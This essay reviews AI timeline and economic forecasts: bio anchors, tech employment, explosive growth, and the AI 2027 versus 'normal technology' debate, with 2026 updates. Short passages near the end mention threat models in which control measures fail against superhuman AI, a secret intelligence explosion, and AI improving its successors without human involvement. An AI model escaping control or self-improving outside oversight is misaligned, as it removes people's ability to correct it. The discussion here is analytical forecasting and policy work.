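Alexander's third method was to calculate an answer rather than collect opinions. Open Philanthropy had asked Ajeya Cotra to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that can do everything as well as humans can, and she finished her report in 2020. In her "biological anchors" model, Cotra used the amount of computation a human brain performs to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI of similar ability. At the time, that would have cost trillions of dollars. But chips get cheaper, companies spend more, and better algorithms get more out of each chip, so at some point the price falls to what somebody is willing to pay.

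If the training run needs N times as much compute as the largest run today, and effective compute (the amount available, adjusted for better algorithms) grows by a factor of g each year, the wait is log N ÷ log g years. Cotra took a weighted average over several anchors because she didn't trust any single estimate of N. One anchor was all the computation done by animal brains in evolutionary history, most of it in nematode worms.

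In 2020, her median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI was 2052. Two years later she moved it to 2040, partly because GPT models had impressed her and partly because she had adopted a less demanding definition of transformative AI and corrected some inputs, such as the price of compute. Alexander was a little disappointed because he had hoped an explicit model would be less sensitive to the news.

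Alexander returned to Cotra's forecast in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using a report card by John Crox that drew on data from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra had forecast that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. She was close on spending and chip prices. Most of the error was in algorithmic progress, which she put at 30% a year when it was about 200%. Alexander says effective compute had to grow by twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. By the formula above, that would take about 22 years at Cotra's rate and less than 12 at the real one. When Crox put the new numbers into a later version of the model, by Tom Davidson, the date came out as 2030.

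Cotra admitted that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input. She relied mostly on one study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match an old system halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers couldn't work on that target directly. Later research suggested that progress is instead faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to improve.

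Alexander finds this encouraging, since correcting that one number would have brought the model very close to current expectations. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that the method itself was unsound. It says that multiplying rough guesses works when each is off by a factor of two or so and the errors partly cancel, but not when some of the guesses have no connection to the thing being estimated, and that the nematodes should have been a warning. Alexander responds that the extreme anchors cancel out, so using only the most plausible one hardly changes the date. His critic compares this to an economist averaging the Second Coming and the arrival of aliens into a growth forecast.

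One commenter on Astral Codex Ten also suspected that Cotra had unintentionally steered towards a date that sounded respectable. The commenter pointed out that her 2022 update moved in the same direction as general opinion, although she attributed the change largely to further thought and conversation. Alexander answered that only one suitable study of algorithmic progress existed in 2020, so she had little room to choose. The commenter wasn't satisfied, because the update also shortened the forecast in several other ways.

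Alexander passed on a narrower objection in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* that is harder to answer. Cotra assumed that AI was about 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. David Schneider-Joseph noticed that these comparisons would have given much the same number 20 years earlier or 20 years later. If so, part of the model had the same fault as the expert surveys, because its estimate would stay a fixed distance from the present no matter when it was made.

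Cotra's date of 2052 hasn't been proven wrong yet. Events have refuted her figure for algorithms, but the case against the date itself is that most informed people now expect an earlier one. The corrected date of 2030 has the same weakness, because it matches current opinion and the commenter worried that opinion had shaped her original answer.

### Ten to forty years

Alexander found fault with all three methods, but he didn't think he could have replaced his 5,000 words with "WE DON'T KNOW." He thought the forecasts contained some information, even the bad 2022 survey. He also argued that everyone already has some view, since almost nobody thinks transformative AI is as likely in the next 20 seconds as in 20 years. And he said people use "we don't know" to cheat, by saying that nobody can be sure it's soon and then acting as if it must be late, or the reverse. His best guess was that transformative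 AI would arrive 10 to 40 years from then, with a wide margin for error in either direction. He warned readers not to shift that range just because they felt the forecasters were too excitable or too cautious, since the forecasters had already thought about their own biases.

Alexander's 2023 forecast of 10 to 40 years covers 2033 to 2063, so it is too early to call it wrong. But in February 2026 he described a debate with dates ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and by then he had helped write AI 2027, a scenario with much earlier dates than his forecast. Many informed people now give dates before 2033.

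The range has held up better than Alexander's warning against shaving years off the forecasts. He had noticed that all three forecasts moved earlier over the previous three years. When forecasts keep moving in one direction, it is reasonable to suspect that they haven't moved far enough, and a reader who ignored his advice and subtracted some years would be closer to his current view.

He has since found the advice hard to follow himself. In 2026 he asked two AI superforecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centers. His own movement has put a great deal of money and effort into this cause. They put the chance at 1% and 2.2%, and he didn't accept it. He argued in Astral Codex Ten that the question is unlike those on which such systems have proved themselves, and that AI experts have in the past beaten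 superforecasters at predicting the course of AI. He admitted that rejecting the forecasts was "a bad look". His reason is still a decent one, and the 2023 essay did make an exception for people with more expertise than the experts, but most people who want to overrule a forecast believe they qualify for that exception.

### Counting tech jobs

Mann's *AI Isn’t Coming for Tech Jobs—Yet* forecasts something much easier to check, the percentage change in US employment in computer and mathematical occupations between 2023 and 2025, as measured by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. He multiplied four factors to get his estimate.

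| Factor | What it stands for | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Growth without language models | 2.6% a year in the past, or about 5% over two years, lowered because of interest rates and layoffs |
| 1.035 | Jobs in new industries built on language models | 10% in the long run × 0.35 |
| 1.01 | Extra demand because programming gets cheaper | 5% in the long run × 0.55 × 0.35 |
| 0.97 | Jobs lost to language models | 15% in the long run × 0.55 × 0.35 |

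The 0.55 is Mann's estimate of adoption, the share of developers who would use language models for most of their programming by 2025. He estimated that about 10% did so in 2023 and assumed adoption would follow a curve like that of smartphones, with a range of 35% to 75%. The 0.35 is his estimate of integration, or how far businesses would have reorganized around the technology. Tech workers stay in a job for four years on average, so he started from 50% for a two-year period and lowered it to 35% because organizations change slowly. New industries use the technology by definition, so he didn't scale the factor for new industries by adoption.

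Both remaining long-run figures depend on productivity. Research at GitHub suggested that developers code 55% faster with AI, and they spend about 45% of their time coding, so AI makes them about 25% more productive. Four people can then do the work of five, at 20% less cost. Mann assumed a price elasticity of −0.25 for developers, meaning that demand rises 0.25% for each 1% fall in price, so a 20% fall in cost adds 5% to demand. He based his estimate of job losses on bank tellers. Cash machines could do about 60% of a teller's work, and he expected teller jobs to end up 45% below their peak, or 0.75% of jobs lost for each 1% of the work machines could do. At that rate, if AI can replace 20% of a developer's work, 15% of developer jobs would be lost.

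Mann's forecast implied growth of about 5.5% (1.04 × 1.035 × 1.01 × 0.97 ≈ 1.055). The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported 5,177,400 jobs in May 2023 (*Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*) and 5,260,110 in May 2025 (*Occupational Employment and Wages — May 2025*, 2026), a rise of 1.6%. Mann was right that there would be no mass displacement by 2025 and that the total would grow. But his forecast implied about 280,000 new jobs, and there were about 83,000. He gave no range for the final number, so it's impossible to say how surprised he should be.

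The adoption estimate can't explain the miss. Across Mann's range, the model gives between 4.8% and 6.3%, and it would give 3.8% even if every developer had adopted the technology. The 4% baseline is well above actual growth, so growth may have slowed for reasons unrelated to AI. The factor for new industries may also have contributed to the error, because it is based only on an analogy with the share of developer jobs that involve machine learning. Without that factor, the model gives 1.9%, which is close to the real figure but could be a coincidence.

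Mann was probably right to forecast low integration. Interviews with tech workers in Second Thoughts' *First, They Came for the Software Engineers…* suggested that AI had not yet fundamentally transformed most tech jobs in 2025. Most of those interviewed worked in the tech sector, where one would expect the change to come first.

The official count also lags behind changes in employment because each estimate combines survey responses from three years. The figure for May 2025 includes answers from as far back as November 2022. A total can also hide shifts between groups. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found falling employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, which even a perfect answer to Mann's question would not have shown. They used monthly payroll records for millions of workers up to September 2025 and tracked software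 developers aged 22 to 25 as a separate group.

Mann's forecast for 2030 was only a hunch that demand for human developers might reach a tipping point and begin to fall. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026) instead projects that AI will drive strong job growth in computer and mathematical occupations, with a third more data scientists by 2034.

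## How fast do its writers expect AI to change the world?

Mann and the Bureau of Labor Statistics both forecast an economy in which people still do most of the work. In the same June 2023 issue as Mann's piece, the economist Matt Clancy and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu asked what would happen to growth if AI could do nearly all work, including running companies and designing experiments.

### Explosive growth

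In *The Great Inflection?*, Clancy and Besiroglu debate whether AI will cause explosive growth, which they define as growth of at least ten times the past century's average for at least a decade. GDP per person grew by about 2% a year in the 20th century, so the threshold is about 20% a year. Ten years of that would make people six times richer, a gain that would take about 90 years at 2%. Besiroglu gave a 65% chance that AI able to do most or all human tasks would cause explosive growth. Clancy gave 10% to 20%, depending on his mood.

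Besiroglu starts from a standard model in which output depends on capital, labour and ideas. With twice the machines and twice the workers, an economy can run two copies of every factory, so output doubles even without new ideas. But twice as many people also have more ideas, and everyone can use the same idea at once, so output more than doubles. For much of history, he argues, extra output supported more people, who had more ideas, and growth accelerated. Modern growth settled at around 2% because human populations can only grow by a few percent a year. Electricity and computers didn't change that, since neither could fully replace a worker. AI could, and an economy can increase its supply of chips much faster than its population.

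Clancy accepts that the model has this implication, but he answers with another model, by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which inventing something takes a huge number of different tasks, all of them necessary. If machines do half the tasks instantly, the other half still take people as long as before, unless the displaced workers move over to help. When machines do a share s of the tasks, each remaining task gets 1 ÷ (1 − s) times as many people, so automating half of the tasks doubles the speed of progress. By that formula, reaching Besiroglu's threshold would require the automated share to jump suddenly to 90%.

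Slow automation can leave growth unchanged. Suppose that each year machines take over 1% of tasks, but innovation gets harder, so every task needs 1% more hours. The two effects cancel and growth stays at 2%, which is roughly what happened in the 20th century. Growth becomes explosive only if automation speeds up a lot or machines do every task.

Besiroglu thinks this underrates partial automation. If AI did 75% of tasks, it might take ten times as many digital workers to match the effect of doubling all human inputs, but he expects the number of digital workers to grow by at least that much. Even if AI couldn't do the other quarter of tasks, he thinks output could rise tenfold or a hundredfold. That would count as explosive growth if it happened quickly enough, since a decade of explosive growth raises output only sixfold.

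Clancy's best evidence against this is that machines have replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and people who did calculations by hand, and the growth rate didn't change. Besiroglu replies that those machines each automated a small piece of production and required expensive changes around it, while a general AI could take over many tasks at once. More compute can also substitute for some of the engineering that automation used to require.

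His argument depends on compute continuing to grow. He says that the compute used to train AI had doubled every six months over the past decade and had risen 100-million-fold, though six-month doublings would only give a factor of about a million. In the same issue, Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff* asked whether chips could sustain that growth. She expected transistors to stop shrinking around 2030, because heat would switch smaller ones on and off at random and light can't etch much finer patterns. She worried more about memory, because in 20 years chips had become 90,000 times faster at arithmetic but only 30 times faster at moving data to and from memory. If memory speed became the limit, training compute could grow no more than threefold by 2030, a world she compared to "getting GPT-5 in 2040". OpenAI had released GPT-5 by 2025, although a model's name is a poor measure of its size.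 She offered this as one scenario, and also said that better algorithms might keep AI improving after chips stalled. Algorithms turned out to improve much faster than Cotra had assumed in her biological anchors model.

By the end of the debate, Clancy and Besiroglu agree that explosive growth most likely requires accelerating or complete automation, but they disagree about how fast AI would take over tasks. Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks". Crops need time to grow, diseases need time to progress in a clinical trial, and builders need planning permission. Audiences pay to see human performers even though recordings of better ones are free. Some intelligence would go into contests with no net gain, such as advertising wars. Where AI faces no bottleneck, the product may get so cheap that it hardly counts in GDP any more.

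Besiroglu has an answer to most items on the list. He says engineers who now launch one rocket, watch it explode and redesign it could launch dozens of designs at once. Simulations could replace some drug trials, and the money at stake would put enormous pressure on regulators. Clancy finds these answers speculative, and says his case rests on the bottlenecks' combined effect, so no single one has to hold. That makes his position hard to refute, but also hard to test before the AI exists. He applies the same scepticism to forecasting, saying that if reasoning were powerful enough to predict an economy so unlike our own, an AI with far more of it could probably remake the world.

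Both probabilities are conditional on AI that nobody has built, so neither can be tested yet. Clancy proposed meeting again when GDP per person has tripled, which would take about 55 years at 2% annual growth and about six at 20%.

### A speed limit

One of Clancy's bottlenecks was that an AI might have to learn some jobs at the pace of a human apprentice, because the data appears no faster than that. Arvind Narayanan makes this the centre of his case in the 2025 conversation between Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*

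He thinks AI can learn to handle unusual situations, but that it will often have to do so while working inside real organisations. Developers must wait for failures to happen, and few customers want to be the ones affected. The consequences of an error matter as well as the supply of data. A tool that writes research reports is already useful because a person can ignore a bad paragraph, but when a shopping agent makes a mistake, it has already spent someone's money.

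Ajeya Cotra asks whether AI could learn most of the skills it needs in cheaper settings. Companies can train a model on games, code and simulated offices, and can use it on their own staff's work. If those skills transfer, a model that has done 10 million practice runs on video games might need 10,000 examples of a lawyer's work instead of 10 million. Narayanan sees a gap between what models can do and how reliably they do it. Cotra suspects this gap comes from a few missing skills, mainly noticing one's own mistakes and learning from little data. Once AI reaches human level at those, reliability might improve in many jobs at once.

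Narayanan's favourite counterexample is rock-paper-scissors. He asks a chatbot to go first, sees its move and wins every time. When he asked one model why he was so good, it answered that he must be able to read robot minds. The model had learned the game but didn't account for how taking turns in a chat ruins it. He also tried two newer models. GPT-4o answered as if it were human, which he considered a step backwards. o3-mini identified that he was choosing his moves to beat it but still got confused about turn-taking. He doubts that stronger reasoning can make up for a poor understanding of context.

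Cotra worries that AI companies may put just enough effort into products to keep investors happy, while using their best systems to speed up AI research. The outside world would then see little change until a very capable system appeared. Narayanan expects the effects to stay gradual whatever goes on inside the companies. Cotra points out that they disagree partly because they are asking different questions. He asks when AI will have reached every job, which depends on the most cautious hospital or court. She asks where the first disaster could happen, and criminals could cause one because they won't wait for a regulator's approval.

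The most useful part of the conversation is the list of things that would change Narayanan's mind:

- Skills learned in games transfer well to open-ended tasks, or somebody develops a real-world ability, such as planning weddings, almost entirely in a lab.
- A small team builds an agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell. A general assistant that could send emails and book flights in 2025 or 2026, well enough that people wanted it, would also be "a big shift".
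- In cybersecurity, attackers gain on defenders as AI improves. This would persuade him that some level of capability is too dangerous to develop without restraint.
- AI companies start deferring to their own systems across broad areas, letting them lead teams, decide on purchases and move large sums.

Cotra proposed several of these tests but commits herself to less, since she never names a result that would make her give up her view. She agrees that transfer is what divides her from Narayanan, which implies that a lasting need for job-specific data would count against her view. She hopes he is right, because harms would then appear in small forms that people could learn from. Collier later relied on the same hope in her case for gradual progress.

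Their views were closest on policy. Cotra asked what he would do if an experiment showed that AI could talk random high school students through making smallpox. He said he would rather control the supply of materials, but granted that some kind of pause could be justified if the evidence was strong and attackers had no equally good open model available. He was much more willing to require companies to disclose how they use AI internally, and asked why anyone would argue for restricting open models if governments can't achieve even that.

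### Eleven points of agreement

AI speeding up AI research, which worries Cotra, also drives the scenario in *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). In it, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Twelve days after *AI 2027* came out, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word allows for enormous change, but they reject treating AI as something like a separate species. That September, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) discussed why a middle ground between the two essays is hard to find in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*.

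Two months after that, they and three of the scenario's authors signed a list of points they agreed on. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, had attended a two-day workshop in July 2025 with Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, where the participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then brought the group together and wrote a first draft from their conversations, which the others revised until it represented their views. Collier edited the final piece, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, by Lifland, Larsen and colleagues.

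The agreement depends on how the essay defines strong AGI, which is AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, faster and more cheaply. They all agree that AI will be a fairly normal technology until then, and that when it automates one part of a job, people will move to the parts it can't do. They also agree that strong AGI within the next decade wouldn't be normal at all. They expect AI to match experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, perhaps by 2027 or 2028, yet none of them would be very surprised if in 2029 it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris. They all think AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet.

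On policy, they agree that nobody has solved alignment, that current AI shouldn't control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that developers should face independent audits. They want governments to understand the industry better, and they think it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy. They also agree that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one.

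All of them also thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Eli Lifland's was 2035. When they published AI 2027 that April, their medians had been 2028, 2031 and 2031. The title refers to the year they considered most likely, which was earlier than any of their medians.

"Possible by 2027 or 2028" and "none of us would be that surprised" rule out very little, so two people with quite different probabilities can agree with both. The underlying disagreement remains. AI 2027 predicts that once AI does all of AI research, progress will accelerate sharply and AI's remaining flaws will soon disappear. Narayanan and Kapoor think that no lab can build strong AGI by itself, because what counts as general ability depends on the environment, and learning from that environment takes time. They expect people to outperform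 the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. The two sides also differ about safety. Kokotajlo's group expects other ways of controlling AI to fail as it becomes superhuman, which would leave alignment as the only protection.

### What 2026 has added

The benchmark prediction looks right. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, up from a best score of about 5% in July 2025. This is only one benchmark, and Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that high scores wouldn't make the underlying jobs easy to automate.

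The signatories did worse on discovery. They expected that in early 2029 AI would still not be able to "independently discover new science". In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. One can still defend the prediction by arguing that a named person shares the credit, or that mathematics isn't an experimental science, but it already needs defending with more than two years to go. The proof is weaker evidence against the speed limit, because Narayanan would expect AI to do best in a field like mathematics, where a wrong step does little harm and a computer can catch it.

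Personal assistants are a more direct test. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026) describes Dots, agents that browse the web, send email and make purchases through a user's accounts, now open to subscribers paying $20 a month. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026) quotes Meta's chief executive as saying that over 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse, the rival to Dots, within six weeks. So something like the assistant Cotra described did arrive by the end of 2026, and people want it. But sign-ups don't measure how often it makes mistakes such as buying the wrong ticket, so they don't settle Narayanan's point about reliability.

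Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports more than 100,000 flaws by mid-November, a surge that the security firm VulnCheck mostly credits to AI. Attackers still exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, so the number exploited has also about doubled, from fewer than 700 to roughly 1,400. It's hard to tell from these figures whether attackers or defenders are winning. Narayanan wanted repeated contests between automated attackers and automated defenders, which would measure the balance much better than a count of flaws.

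The evidence on how AI companies use AI internally is the most important and hardest to check. Anthropic said in May 2026 that Claude had written 80% of the code it merged. In a report that Anthropic commissioned, METR estimated in November that the company was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence on the grounds that it might help competitors, as Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Everyone who signed the joint essay had wanted information about AI capabilities to reach the public quickly.

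### One report, two conclusions

Kokotajlo's group brought its dates forward again over most of 2026. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. By April, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate of progress to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace.

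On 10 November, after METR's report came out, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI would probably surpass human AI researchers in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that before 2028 AI would be able to automate all white-collar work, a capability close to what the joint essay called strong AGI. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down. They called for an industry-wide pause, or at least a much slower pace, arguing that companies aren't on track to align such a system.

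The size of this update is a reason for caution. METR's figures implied that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, and less than three months earlier even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given that less than a 4% chance. When the group kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, the model's median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. But a result to which the model gave so low a probability is also evidence that the model is wrong, and the group admits that it couldn't establish why. Simpler extrapolations that don't rely on the full model mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They make the forecast more robust, although several use Anthropic's own data or METR's estimate.

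In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR's report covers how far AI is automating AI research but has no evidence about the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that beats experts at everything else. People who expect slow change mostly doubt this step because it may require data from outside the lab. Tadepalli also suspects that some of the acceleration came from having more compute for experiments.

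Narayanan draws the same distinction in a note on a chart in which Anthropic shows how much of its research AI has automated. The highest level of automation was still at 0%. In 2025 he had said that broad deference to AI inside companies would be "really strong evidence" against him, and the chart shows some movement toward that. He hasn't changed his mind, because AI can write nearly all of a company's code, as it already does at many firms, without making its engineers unnecessary or its products clearly better. He expects people to keep the parts of a job that nobody can write down as a task. This is a reasonable reading of the chart, but if people can always move to work that AI can't yet do, it is hard to say how much automation would count against him. He names one exception, a closed loop in which AI builds its successors without people, and he thinks regulators should concentrate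 on that.

Narayanan (2026) had made the same exception in July, in *What will be left for us to work on?* He argued that his framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves AI, breaks the continuity, but added that no milestone in a lab would suddenly put everyone out of work. On 10 November, the same day as the other group's forecast, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced STABL, a research organisation that will study what slows AI's effects on society. They still think people and institutions set the pace more than AI's capabilities do, and they want society to get better at absorbing shocks.

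Kokotajlo no longer accepts one of the eleven points. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that by late November he thought there was a better than even chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His opponent in the debate, Ege Erdil, put the chance at around 20% and gave 2040 as his median for full automation. They agreed that even a 20% chance was enough for governments to need a plan. Erdil does expect AI to be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam by 2027, which would let Cotra and Narayanan test how much of that skill transfers to tasks like planning a wedding.
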